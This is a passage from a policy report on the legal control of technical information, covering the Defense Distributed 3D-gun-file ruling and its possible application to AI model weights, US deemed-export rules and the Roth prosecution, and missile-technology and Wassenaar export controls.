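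Krause reviewed *Bernstein* and *Junger*, the encryption cases in which appeals courts had treated source code as speech, and *Corley*, a 2001 case in which the defendant had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit, the appeals court in New York, said that instructions addressed to a computer are never protected speech, but that a program's communication with its user sometimes is. It presumed that code was protected when one programmer used it to inform another. It still upheld the ban on the DVD program because the ban was aimed at what the program did.

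Krause agreed that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that judges can't assume it does, because code always has a function. The judges in *Junger* had compared code to a musical score, but she thought the comparison failed because a score cannot carry out a task just by having been written. She cited the law professor Orin Kerr's observation that robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach bank robbery, though nobody has a constitutional right to do it. She also cited cases in which courts treated aeronautical charts as technical tools, like a compass, even though they are full of information.

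Under her test, anyone who claims protection must show that the particular use of the code the law restricts communicates ideas. A court should look at five things:

1. the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is human-readable source code or object code;
2. how people use it in context;
3. who is communicating through it, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine;
4. whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both;
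5. what it communicates, if anything.

Code with no expressive purpose, use or intent falls outside the First Amendment. Krause didn't say how to weigh the five factors when they conflict, which they often will.

### Why the complaint failed

Krause did not apply the test to individual files because she found that the company had not told the court enough about them. Its complaint covered a mixture, from Liberator files to plain-text notes on federal gun laws. New Jersey's law doesn't restrict notes about gun laws, and she could not tell which of the other files it did restrict, what they conveyed or how people used them. The company had asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", and she dismissed this as a bare conclusion.

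The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add the missing facts, but the company declined, so the Third Circuit upheld a final dismissal. The court also rejected a claim that the law was too vague. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to bring a Second Amendment claim because none of them said the law had stopped them from printing a gun.

Wilson told Courthouse News that the ruling was "a purposeful evasion of the question". He has a point about how it treated one of the company's arguments. The company had said that its files do not run by themselves, and that making a gun from them takes more software and human judgement. Krause quoted the first statement but never explained why it counted for so little. Still, the company could have picked one file and described what an engineer learns from it. In an *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (Flores, 2026), its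 lawyer objected to having to prove expressiveness file by file, which suggests the company wanted a broader ruling instead.

The court left open whether files for printing guns can be protected speech. Krause wrote that she had "no occasion to consider the specific properties of CAD and CAM files", the two types of design and manufacturing file in the case. Another publisher with a fuller complaint could still win protection for the same files. Both supporters and opponents of gun control have nonetheless reported that the court held all such files unprotected. AmmoLand's headline was *Third Circuit Rules 3D-Printed Gun Files Are Not Protected Speech* (2026), and Everytown Law (2026), which campaigns for gun control, announced that the court had found no constitutional barrier to regulating the files. The Second Amendment Foundation, on the losing side, described the ruling more accurately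 in *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026), which said the dismissal rested largely on technicalities and gaps in the facts.

### The petition to the Supreme Court

On 10 April, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case, as Knapp (2026) reported in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*. On 10 August, the company and the foundation petitioned the Supreme Court (No. 26-184) to decide where the case should have been heard and when the First Amendment covers code.

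Blackman and Flores argue that Krause considered function too early. Under *Junger*, code that communicates is speech, and what it can do matters only when a court decides how far the government may regulate it. They say courts already treat threats and incitement this way, accepting that the words are speech and then asking when the government may punish them. They also complain that the test could require expert-level technical detail before a plaintiff can gather evidence. On 27 February, about two weeks after the ruling, a federal judge in Florida adopted the test and refused temporary relief to another plaintiff, CTRLPew.

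New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but the Court asked for a response on 24 September. According to Edwards, a single justice can prompt such a request, so it is weak evidence of the outcome. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) shows that the state filed its opposition on 25 November. As of 2 December, the Court had not decided whether to take the case.

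The company's refusal to add facts may count against it, since the justices might prefer a case with a fuller description of the code. Its lawyers reply that more detail would make no difference because the existing complaint is enough under *Junger*. Even if the company wins, the law could survive. The Third Circuit never decided whether New Jersey can justify the law, and in *Corley* the government won even though the court accepted that the code was speech.

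### Whether the files stayed available

The files were missing from Defense Distributed's own website for about five years after the 2013 order, returned briefly in July 2018, and have been online with screening since 2020. Other people put copies on file-sharing sites such as the Pirate Bay within days of the 2013 order. It is unclear whether any single copy stayed up continuously, but an order addressed to Defense Distributed could not remove the copies.

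New Jersey's law applies to anyone who shares the files with an unlicensed resident, but a public website is much easier for the state to notice than a file passed between friends. Other states have also gone after hosts. Bearing Arms (2026), a gun-rights news site, reported that California was pursuing several gun owners thousands of miles away for hosting files for gun parts. Legal pressure has changed how Defense Distributed does business, but there is little sign that it has stopped people who want the Liberator from getting it.

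### Model weights under the test

The opinion does not mention AI models, so applying its test to model weights requires inference. For an ordinary public release, the argument against coverage looks stronger. Even a model's developers can't interpret most of its weights, so weights are more like object code than source code. Most people who download weights want to run the model. A court could conclude that the file, like an aeronautical chart, is a technical tool that happens to contain information.

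There are also reasonable arguments that the First Amendment protects weights. Weights do nothing until someone loads them into other software, as Defense Distributed said of its gun files. Researchers also examine published weights to learn how models work, and share altered versions so that colleagues can check their results. Because the test depends on the particular use that a law restricts, the First Amendment might protect a researcher who sends weights to other researchers but not a company that supplies the same file to customers.

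A developer could also argue that it chooses which values to train a model to express, and that the weights carry out those choices. Blackman and Flores cite Justice Amy Coney Barrett's similar remark in a 2024 case that an algorithm may simply implement people's expressive choices. This argument works better for a model's answers than for the file that produces them. It would also be less persuasive against a law that restricted weights because they could help someone build a weapon, whatever opinions the model expressed.

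The First Amendment would require the government to show that releasing model weights is dangerous only if it covers weights. In that case, a court following *Junger* would ask for evidence that the harm is real and that the restriction would reduce it. An AI company would probably avoid Defense Distributed's mistake, since its complaint could easily cite many research papers and statements from scientists who study its weights.

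Mark and Scher relied on *Bernstein* to predict that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights, but Krause's opinion supports that prediction better. Her ruling binds federal courts only in New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in California, where federal judges can still follow *Junger* instead.

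## Deemed exports: sharing controlled technology with foreign nationals

Encryption programs and gun files mostly reached foreigners over the internet, but a foreign student can also learn controlled technology by working next to an American engineer, without anything leaving the country. Under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, sharing technology this way is a deemed export to the student's home country and may need a licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justifies the rule in its *Deemed Export FAQs* by saying that no method of disclosing design know-how is more effective than working "side-by-side in a laboratory or on the production floor".

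### What counts as a release

The deemed export rule in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) covers the release of technology or source code. Technology can include instructions for installing or repairing a listed item, and this technology stays controlled even when used for a less sensitive product.

Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15* (2016), technology is released when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or when someone passes it on to a foreign person in speech or writing. A factory tour could therefore be a release if foreign visitors can learn from the equipment how to build it, but not if they see only a closed cabinet. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the Commerce Department's use of the rule against AI model access in June 2026, cites BIS's explanation that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release and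 that potential access is not one.

A deemed export occurs only when technology is actually revealed to a foreign national, so employers don't have to seek a licence for every foreign engineer who works in the same building as a controlled file. The rule also makes violations harder to prove, because investigators have to show what technology someone revealed, and a login or door-pass record may show only that a person could have seen it.

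The deemed export rule doesn't cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The regulation gives no reason, but the exclusion fits the rule's focus on revealing know-how, since people who run a program usually learn little about how it was written. They might reverse-engineer the source code, though the Harvard Law Review essay describes this as difficult and inefficient. Other export rules can still apply to object code, so a foreign employee could run a controlled program in Ohio without a licence but might need one to take a copy home.

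### Whose nationality counts

Under the rule, a foreign person is anyone, including a tourist, student or diplomat, who is not a US citizen, a US permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee or someone with asylum. If someone has ties to several countries, Commerce uses their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. In an example from BIS, an Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of the United Kingdom and then visits the United States counts as British for licensing purposes.

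The State Department's arms-export rules (ITAR) are stricter than the Commerce Department's. The Government Accountability Office's *Export Controls* (2022) explains that ITAR treats a release to a foreign national as an export to every country where that person holds permanent residency or has ever held citizenship. If an Iranian engineer becomes a British citizen, Commerce asks only whether the technology may go to Britain, while the State Department also asks about Iran, even if the engineer gave up Iranian citizenship decades ago. A new citizenship can therefore change the answer under Commerce's rules, although its Bureau of Industry and Security may consider family, work and financial ties when someone's status is unclear.

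Foreign persons do not automatically need a licence. GAO's *Export Controls* (2011) describes how the employer checks whether the technology is on the control list, then whether exporting it to the person's home country requires a licence, and finally whether any exception applies.

The person's employer can also matter. BIS considers the case of an Indian engineer on sabbatical from an organisation on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that face special restrictions. Because the engineer still works for that organisation, an American firm would need a licence to share even technology it could normally send to India freely. An engineer who had left the organisation would face only the ordinary test.

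### Published information and fundamental research

The three steps apply only to technology that the regulations cover. The regulations exclude published information (apart from some encryption software), patent applications, and what universities teach in their courses, so anyone may discuss these with any foreign national.

A second exclusion protects research results before publication. It goes back to National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in September 1985, when officials worried that the Soviet bloc was learning too much from American universities. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control of federally funded research, the government was to classify it. This discouraged agencies from inventing vaguer restrictions for unclassified science,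 though the directive left existing statutes in place.

The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. Commerce and the State Department both use versions of this definition, but the State Department's covers only research at accredited American institutions of higher learning. Under Commerce's rule, researchers must intend to publish, but their work can still qualify if every journal rejects the paper. They lose the exclusion if they accept restrictions on the results for commercial or national security reasons. Researchers who want to avoid licensing therefore have a reason to publish openly.

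The exclusion covers what the research produces, but not everything researchers use to produce it. GAO noted in 2011 that a professor may still need a licence to show a foreign student controlled technology from elsewhere during an otherwise open project.

### One laboratory, three researchers

Suppose a university laboratory employs a US citizen, a permanent resident and an Iranian doctoral student who has no other nationality and no protected status. Their professor brings in a published paper about a sensor on the Commerce Department's control list. All three may read and discuss the paper because it is public.

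The professor also has unpublished design data for the sensor. If the data came from the laboratory's own research, the group plans to publish them, and it has accepted no restrictions, the fundamental research exclusion applies and all three may see the data.

If a company supplied the data in confidence, the exclusion does not apply. The citizen and the permanent resident may still see the data, since neither is a foreign person. For the Iranian student, the professor must go through the three steps, and listed technology for Iran will usually need a licence. The university would then have to apply to Commerce with the student's CV, visa type and list of publications, and keep the data from the student unless it received a licence.

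### The prosecution of J. Reece Roth

The best-known prosecution of a professor for sharing technology with foreign students was brought under arms-export law rather than the Commerce rule. The facts come from the Sixth Circuit's appeal ruling, *United States v. Roth* (2011). In 2004 the US Air Force hired Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a company in Knoxville, Tennessee, to develop plasma actuators, which use electrically charged gas to help control a drone in flight. J. Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, owned a minority share of the company and worked on the project as a consultant.

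Before the second phase, Roth signed a document acknowledging that the work was subject to export controls. The contract also barred foreign nationals. Roth nonetheless proposed to use two of his graduate students, Truman Bonds, an American, and Xin Dai, who was Chinese. After the company objected, they agreed that Bonds would handle the controlled data and Dai would work without it. But Dai gained access to weekly project reports and worked with a test device that engineers had built for the project. Sirous Nourgostar, an Iranian student, also had access to the device.

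Roth then wanted Nourgostar to replace Dai. He told the university's export control officer, Robin Witherspoon, that the research subject was already public. She concluded that the data were controlled and warned him not to take anything from the second phase to China, where he was about to lecture. When he went in May 2006, he took a printed weekly report, project files on a flash drive, and a laptop containing a weapons proposal that included controlled information from Boeing. Nobody opened the electronic files on the trip, but Roth had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email address.

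In September 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, fifteen illegal exports and wire fraud. The judge sentenced him, at 72, to 48 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*.

On appeal, Roth argued that the data could not be defence articles because the next tests would use a commercial aircraft. The Sixth Circuit replied that the rules cover every stage of a project whose goal is a military drone. Roth also argued that prosecutors had to prove he knew the items were on the munitions list. The court held that he only had to know his conduct was unlawful, and upheld all the convictions in January 2011. Export Law Blog reported that Roth took his argument about knowledge to the Supreme Court without success.

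Roth did not raise the First Amendment on appeal, so the judges never considered whether sharing the data was protected speech. His knowledge was unusually easy to prove, because he had signed a contract document and ignored several warnings. Prosecutors would have had much less evidence against a professor who explained the same design to a student in conversation, without a contract or warnings.

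### Licences, refusals and penalties

Deemed export licences cover few foreign workers. BIS's *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2002* records 1,016 deemed export cases that year. From 2004 to 2009, according to GAO, Commerce licensed releases to 3,178 people from 13 countries of concern. In the same period the United States approved about 1.05 million skilled-worker visas in high-technology fields for people from those countries, roughly 330 for every person with a licence. Most of these workers may never have needed a licence, since the technology they used might have been public or unlisted. Nobody had determined how many needed one, and GAO recommended that Commerce do so.

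Officials refuse few export licences. In fiscal year 2021, BIS denied 1.7 per cent of all export applications and returned another 12.3 per cent without action, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump*. The denial rate for deemed exports alone may differ. Officials also attach security conditions to almost all deemed export licences, so an approval can still restrict the recipient.

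Penalties are rarer still. GAO found that only 16 deemed export investigations closed between 2004 and 2009 had led to penalties, three of them criminal cases. Commerce fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million, with the largest fine at $560,000, and barred one company and two individuals from exporting for 20 years. In fiscal year 2025, BIS investigations of all kinds of exports led to 65 convictions. One defendant received 15 months in prison in a case involving air force technical data and a foreign national. Many of the others had smuggled physical goods such as guns or aircraft parts.

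### What the auditors found

These low numbers could mean that most employers comply or that officials miss most violations, and the auditors' work gives some reason to suspect the second. Commerce screened about 54,000 visa applications for possible unlicensed releases in 2001, but only 150 in 2009. Officials told GAO that following leads produced better investigations, but gave no documents to support this. The 2001 screening had, however, produced only about 160 referrals to field offices, or roughly one for every 340 applications.

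GAO recommended in 2002 that Commerce check whether employers followed their licence conditions. Commerce started a monitoring programme in 2006 but dropped it after 2007, citing other priorities and its budget. Even Commerce was sometimes confused about when an employer needed a licence. On Commerce's advice, the National Institutes of Health, a government research agency, applied for 37 licences. Commerce spent 17 months processing them before telling the agency that it no longer needed to apply.

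Most of the nine universities that GAO visited for its report *Export Controls* (2020) had robust compliance practices in four areas, according to Arnold & Porter's *Export Control Compliance at University* (2020). GAO's report criticised the government for guidance that did not address the issues most relevant to universities. The sample is small, and robust practices do not guarantee compliance, since Roth's university also had a competent export control officer.

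Export Compliance Daily (2021) reported that Commerce made more than 658 visits to companies in 2020 to check on deemed exports. At universities, officials rely heavily on outreach, meeting administrators to explain the risks. In 2022 GAO found that Commerce used no risk analysis to decide which universities to approach. The Department of Homeland Security had ranked about 150 universities, but by only one risk factor.

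### Talent and discrimination

Employers object that the rule drives away skilled people. American companies compete for engineers with foreign firms that don't face the same licensing costs, and in 2025 BIS took an average of 62 days to process export applications of all kinds. Defenders of the rule usually reply that foreign governments use some students and employees to collect technology, and that a licence application lets officials examine the person and set conditions before that person receives the technology.

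The government has accepted the talent argument for some of its most sensitive technology. In October 2022 it tightened controls on exporting advanced computing and chip-making technology to China, but exempted deemed exports from the new licence requirement. American companies could therefore share this technology with Chinese employees in the United States without a licence, though sending it to China still required one. Officials judged that access to foreign talent would do more for national security than requiring licences would, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024).

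The inspector general did not dispute that judgement, but objected that BIS had no plan for managing the risk. BIS replied that companies already vet employees, limit access and use nondisclosure agreements, because a leak could ruin them. That threat gives a company good reason to protect its own secrets, but less reason to protect technology that matters more to the country than to the company's profits. BIS also had no programme for checking whether the companies' precautions worked. In August 2024, BIS agreed to take further action.

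GAO reported that some members of Congress, Asian-American organisations and researchers were also concerned that efforts to protect research encouraged ethnic profiling. Much of the criticism concerned the Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022. Its critics said that most of the researchers it indicted were charged with making false statements or hiding ties to Chinese institutions, not with theft or espionage. These criticisms bear more on the enforcement of research security in general than on the deemed export rule.

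BIS answers that the rule restricts the release of technology and does not regulate hiring. This is formally true, but a small company that can't wait two months for a licence might prefer an applicant who doesn't need one. Defenders can add that the rule depends on legal status, not ethnicity, so a naturalised citizen born in China has the same access as any other American. That makes the rule fairer but limits what it can prevent, since citizens can pass on technology too. Both Roth and Allen Ho, the engineer who went to prison for helping a Chinese nuclear company, were Americans.

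## Controls on missile technology and software

An American export rule can stop an engineer in Ohio from helping a foreign missile programme, but the programme can then hire one in France. In April 1987 the United States and six allies tried to close this gap by applying the same guidelines to the same list of exports. Their arrangement, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), covers software and know-how as well as rockets.

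### A voluntary agreement among exporters

Five countries began the talks in 1983, and Canada and Japan joined later, according to *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a profile by NTI, an American non-proliferation group. The regime now has 35 members, including Russia, India and South Korea but not China.

Members of the MTCR, which is not a treaty, write its guidelines into their own export laws and tell each other about the licences they refuse, so that a rival supplier doesn't fill the order. The guidelines leave each export to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the government concerned, so no member can veto another's sale. The regime itself has no penalties, but according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* (2021), American law requires the United States to punish those who export listed items to certain countries, usually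 by barring them from American government contracts, aid and arms for two years.

The strictest rules apply to rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The founders assumed that a country's first nuclear warhead would weigh at least 500 kilograms and that a strategic strike would need a range of at least 300 kilometres. A missile can fly further with a lighter payload, so officials have to consider what it could do with a different payload as well as what the seller advertises.

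Chemical and biological payloads can weigh far less than 500 kilograms, so in 1993 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime extended it to missiles that might carry them. This meant judging the buyer's intentions as well as the missile's performance. If a government concludes that a buyer wants any missile or listed item to deliver weapons of mass destruction, it should presume against the sale.

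Category I of the list contains complete systems above the threshold, their main subsystems and the related software and technology. Governments should apply "a strong presumption to deny" these exports whatever their purpose, and approve them only rarely, with binding assurances from the buyer's government. Category II contains shorter-range or lighter systems, as well as materials and components, many of which have civilian uses. Governments have more freedom to approve these exports.

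The guidelines completely prohibit only one kind of export, production facilities for Category I items. The ban covers manufacturing equipment and the software built into it, so plans for a missile factory fall under the presumption of denial instead. NTI describes it as a ban on production technology, which is broader than the guidelines' wording. Under the guidelines, governments should examine design and production know-how as closely as equipment, but only "to the extent permitted by national legislation", which allows for constitutional limits such as the First Amendment.

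### A guidance program and a simulator

The list is the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), which is 82 pages long. Each item has separate headings for equipment, production and test equipment, materials, software and technology, although some headings are empty.

A missile's guidance set shows how the headings work together. The set measures the missile's position and speed and sends commands to correct its course. Entry 2.A.1.d covers sets that could steer a Category I rocket with an error of no more than 3.33 per cent of its range. The annex measures error as the radius of the circle around the target in which half the payloads land. At a range of 300 kilometres, the limit is 10 kilometres, so the entry covers even fairly crude sets.

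A separate entry, 2.D.3, covers the software that operates a controlled guidance set. It also covers software that improves a less accurate set enough to meet the control threshold. A company could therefore export a Category I item by emailing an upgrade for a guidance set that was previously too inaccurate to be in Category I.

Entry 2.E.1 covers the knowledge needed to develop, produce or use the guidance set or its software. The annex's definition of technology includes blueprints, formulae and algorithms, as well as training, consulting and "working knowledge". All three entries belong to Category I, though governments may treat guidance sets and software for manned aircraft or shorter-range missiles as Category II.

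Controls on software that simulates a missile's flight are looser. Entry 16.D.1 covers software specially designed to model Category I rockets or their main subsystems, and 16.E.1 covers the related know-how. Both entries are in Category II, even though the software could help someone design a Category I missile. The annex also defines "specially designed" narrowly, to mean that the product has no other function or use, so a general aerodynamics package that engineers also use for cars would fall outside 16.D.1.

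Governments can still restrict such a package through catch-all controls. An exporter needs permission for an unlisted item if the government has told the exporter that the item may be meant for a missile carrying weapons of mass destruction. Exporters who learn of such a use themselves should report it. These controls work only if someone knows how the customer plans to use the item.

The annex exempts basic scientific research, technology in the public domain and mass-market software. A licence for a piece of equipment also covers the minimum know-how needed to install and maintain it. The seller may later send software that fixes defects, provided it does not otherwise improve the product's performance.

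Members can change the annex only by consensus. The March 2024 revision changed only one entry, on a type of high-strength steel, and the European Union's November 2025 control list still relied on that version, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). Members have found it harder to enforce the rules on knowledge than to write them. NTI's history records concern about intangible transfers at their meetings in 2012, 2013, 2014 and 2017, long after the annex first covered technology.

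### Loral, Hughes and the Chinese rockets

In the 1990s American companies launched satellites on China's Long March rockets, which were cheap but unreliable. According to the MTCR website, the technology in a space launcher is "virtually identical" to that in a ballistic missile, so an engineer who helps to fix a launcher may also be helping to fix missiles.

Hughes lost two satellites in launch failures, Optus B2 in 1992 and Apstar 2 in 1995. According to the House Select Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC*, allegations of technology transfer arose from Hughes employees' investigations of the failures. The employees had given the Chinese information about weaknesses in the fairing, the nose cone that protects a satellite during launch. A Commerce Department official approved the 1995 disclosures without consulting the State or Defense departments.

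On 15 February 1996 another Long March crashed just after lift-off, destroying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by Loral. China Great Wall Industry Corporation, the state company that sold the launches, blamed a broken wire in one frame of the unit that senses the rocket's motion. The insurers wanted an independent review, so the company invited Wah Lim, a senior vice president at Loral, to lead one. Lim recruited engineers from Loral, Hughes and other Western companies. They doubted the Chinese explanation and recommended tests for other possible faults. Chinese engineers later traced the failure to a different frame. Loral sent the reviewers' report to China in May 1996 without a State Department licence, and told the department within weeks.

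The reviewers shipped no parts, but their advice was a defence service under the arms-export rules and needed its own licence. Permission to launch a satellite did not cover help with improving the rocket. The Congressional Research Service (2001) wrote of licences for "the export of assistance". Controlling advice makes sense when a country can already build its own guidance units, since another unit would help it less than learning why the existing ones fail. But useful advice can be as short as a suggestion to test a different component, and such suggestions are hard to keep out of ordinary conversation between a customer and a supplier.

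A special committee of the House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, unanimously approved a classified report in December 1998. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* summarises the public version, which made 38 recommendations. The committee concluded that Loral and Hughes, without the licences the law required, had shown China how to make its rockets more reliable, and that the advice might also improve future ballistic missiles. At least three classified studies reportedly found that the affair had harmed national security.

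In a rebuttal archived by FAS (1999), the Chinese government denied that American experts had guided its engineers to the cause of the 1996 crash. It also argued that the simplified satellite models that manufacturers share with launch companies don't reveal how the satellites are built. The committee was more worried about what China had learned about its own rockets. American scholars who reviewed the committee's report at Stanford University in 1999 thought that some of its facts were wrong and several of its conclusions unwarranted. The inquiry coincided with a political scandal over alleged Chinese money in the 1996 election, and Loral's chairman was a large donor to the Democrats.

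China later reported 28 successful launches in a row, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology of the affair. The American advice may have helped, but Chinese engineers had strong reasons to improve their rockets anyway. The launches are also a poor guide to any effect on missiles, because the public evidence does not show that China used the advice in one.

Loral settled with the State Department in 2002, agreeing to a $20 million fine. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled in early 2003 for $32 million. Lockheed Martin had accepted a $13 million fine in 2000 over separate help with a Chinese rocket motor. Because the companies settled, no court decided whether the First Amendment protects such engineering advice.

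Congress responded by moving the licensing of commercial satellites from the Commerce Department back to the State Department, starting 15 March 1999. This put stricter rules on every satellite, even though the complaint had been about advice on rockets. Most commercial satellites returned to Commerce's list in 2014. The Washington think tank CSIS noted in *(Still) Awaiting Launch* that foreign companies still advertise space products as "ITAR-free", meaning free of the American arms-export rules.

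### The theft from Arrow Tech

Licensing can work on companies like Loral because they have business in the United States to lose, but it does much less to stop thieves. Arrow Tech, an engineering firm in Vermont, sold a program called PRODAS (Projectile Rocket Ordnance Design and Analysis System). Engineers used it to design projectiles ranging from bullets to GPS-guided artillery shells, and to analyse how they would fly. It typically cost between $40,000 and $800,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Iranians Charged with Hacking US Defense Technology Maker*. Customers downloaded a locked copy and opened it with a code from a hardware key.

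Arrow Tech could not legally sell its PRODAS software to Iran without American permission. In July 2017 prosecutors unsealed charges against two Iranians, Mohammed Saeed Ajily and Mohammed Reza Rezakhah, alleging that Ajily had recruited Rezakhah to steal and unlock software, then sold it to Iranian universities, the military and the government. CyberScoop reported that the group had broken into several American defence contractors between 2007 and 2013, working through compromised computers in the United States.

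The charges included computer fraud, wire fraud, breaking sanctions on Iran and exporting a defence article without a licence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Iranian Nationals Charged in Hacking of Vermont Software Company*. The licensing rule gave prosecutors another offence to charge, but it could not have stopped the theft, since a thief has no reason to apply for a licence. Arrow Tech's protections against theft were its network security and the hardware key, and the hackers allegedly got past both.

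The arrest warrants were of limited use while the two men stayed in Iran. Police had arrested a third man in 2013, but the United States returned him to Iran in a prisoner exchange in 2016, VOA reported. The licensing rules probably kept Iranian buyers from purchasing the software lawfully and getting the training and updates that usually come with expensive engineering software. It is unclear how much that mattered to them.

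The MTCR's list probably doesn't cover PRODAS. Engineers use the software for bullets and shells, so it is unlikely to count as "specially designed" to simulate large missiles under the annex's definition. The prosecutors relied on the wider American munitions list.

### Missile programmes that stopped and programmes that continued

After 1987, Argentina, Egypt and Iraq abandoned Condor II, a ballistic missile they were developing together, and Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan shelved or eliminated missile or space-launch programmes. The Arms Control Association credits the regime with helping to slow or stop several programmes by making supplies harder to find and attaching a stigma to the work. It also thinks the regime hampered the missile programmes of Libya and Syria.

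Some of this success came from what members could offer. Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed their ballistic missiles partly to improve their chances of joining. Restraint did not always last. South Korea accepted limits on its missiles' range, then negotiated looser ones, and by 2015 was planning to deploy missiles that could fly 800 kilometres.

North Korea, Iran, Pakistan and India all deployed missiles with ranges of more than 1,000 kilometres despite the Missile Technology Control Regime, each with some foreign help. China contributed heavily to Pakistan's programme, and North Korea became the main source of ballistic missiles for other countries. India was admitted to the regime in 2016 even though it had kept developing its missiles. China applied in 2004, but members rejected it because Chinese organisations were still supplying sensitive technology to North Korea and others.

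These cases are stronger evidence of the regime's limited reach than of a flaw in any particular annex entry. A supplier outside the group can provide finished missiles, parts and advisers together, so its customers' success doesn't show whether parts or knowledge mattered more. The programmes that ended are just as hard to interpret, because governments were also responding to costs and American pressure. Neither the Arms Control Association nor NTI separates the effect of controls on knowledge from that of controls on parts. The Long March inquiry is better evidence that advice can matter, since China apparently benefited from it despite already having experience building rockets. Engineers also have practical skills that blueprints don't contain, which may help explain why the annex lists training and consulting alongside documents.

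Missile technology has continued to spread. The Hague Code of Conduct is a voluntary agreement to show restraint over ballistic missiles. At a 2026 meeting of its signatories, the EU complained that several countries' missile programmes violated UN Security Council resolutions, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Jordan takes over the Chairmanship of the HCoC*.

### American changes in 2025 and 2026

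The United States long interpreted the regime more strictly than its text required. According to CSIS, American officials turned a presumption of denial into a policy of denial, even for close allies. They began to relax this policy for drones because the 1987 rules treat a large drone like a cruise missile. After failing to persuade the other members to change the rules, the first Trump administration announced in 2020 that it would treat certain Category I drones that fly no faster than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II.

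In January 2025 President Biden issued a classified memorandum on the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). CSIS quotes public guidance that called for more flexibility in considering exports of some Category I missiles, drones and space launchers to partners with strong export controls. On 15 September 2025 the State Department said it would review drone exports much as it reviews fighter aircraft exports. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, cites a Reuters report that the change would allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 drones to Saudi Arabia. An American official said the United States wanted to be the leading supplier instead of leaving the market to Turkey and China.

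The other members had no formal way to stop this, since each government interprets the guidelines for itself. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned in 2018 that relaxing the drone rules could make it easier to justify relaxing the rules on conventionally armed missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) reports this warning but describes the effect of the new policy as uncertain.

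Supporters of the changes argue that the world has changed since 1987. According to CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies*, allies with good conventional missiles and drones have less reason to build nuclear weapons. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* goes further and calls for the targeted spread of American missiles, drones "and their technologies". This is a reasonable case for arming allies, but it is harder to keep missile designs within an alliance than the missiles themselves.

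So far the United States has been more willing to sell finished drones than the knowledge needed to build them. Its 2018 proposal to other members would not have changed the treatment of production technology for complete systems. A Commerce Department rule published in the Federal Register (2026) took effect on 20 January 2026 and lets exporters send some long-range cargo and crop-spraying drones to close allies without an individual licence, if the drones cannot carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. For items under missile controls, the new exception covers only the aircraft, so exporters cannot use it to send missile-controlled designs or manufacturing know-how. The department expected the whole rule to eliminate only 30 licence applications a year.

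The United States may loosen its export controls on rockets next. In a new space transportation policy published on 20 August 2026, the White House ordered the State and Commerce departments to update their export controls by 18 December to help American companies sell launch technology to allies. CSIS supports the change but doubts that the detailed regulations will follow, because earlier promises of reform have mostly gone unfulfilled.

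## The Wassenaar Arrangement and its control on hacking software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is broader than the missile regime, covering conventional arms and dual-use goods such as lasers, sensors, computers and encryption. In 2013 its members added tools for breaking into computers, because European companies were selling spyware to repressive governments. Security researchers soon pointed out that the new wording also covered much of their work, and governments spent years narrowing it.

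### How the arrangement works

The arrangement dates from July 1996 and replaced COCOM, the committee through which Western governments had kept technology from the Soviet bloc. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), it has 42 members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, India, Russia and every EU country except Cyprus. China and Israel are not members, though Israel uses the arrangement's dual-use list in its own law.

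NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that members decide by consensus, so one government can block a change that the other 41 want. Like the missile regime, the arrangement is not a treaty, and each member enforces the shared lists through its own law, on its own timetable.

The Arrangement has one list for munitions and another for dual-use items. The dual-use list has nine categories, such as electronics and computers, each divided under much the same headings as the missile annex.

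### The notes on technology and software

Two notes at the front of the dual-use list set the limits on controlling information (Wassenaar Arrangement, *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List*, 2022). Under the General Technology Note, members control technology that is "required" to develop, produce or use a listed item. The arrangement defines "required" technology as only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function that put the item on the list. This technology stays under control even when it is intended for an unlisted product.

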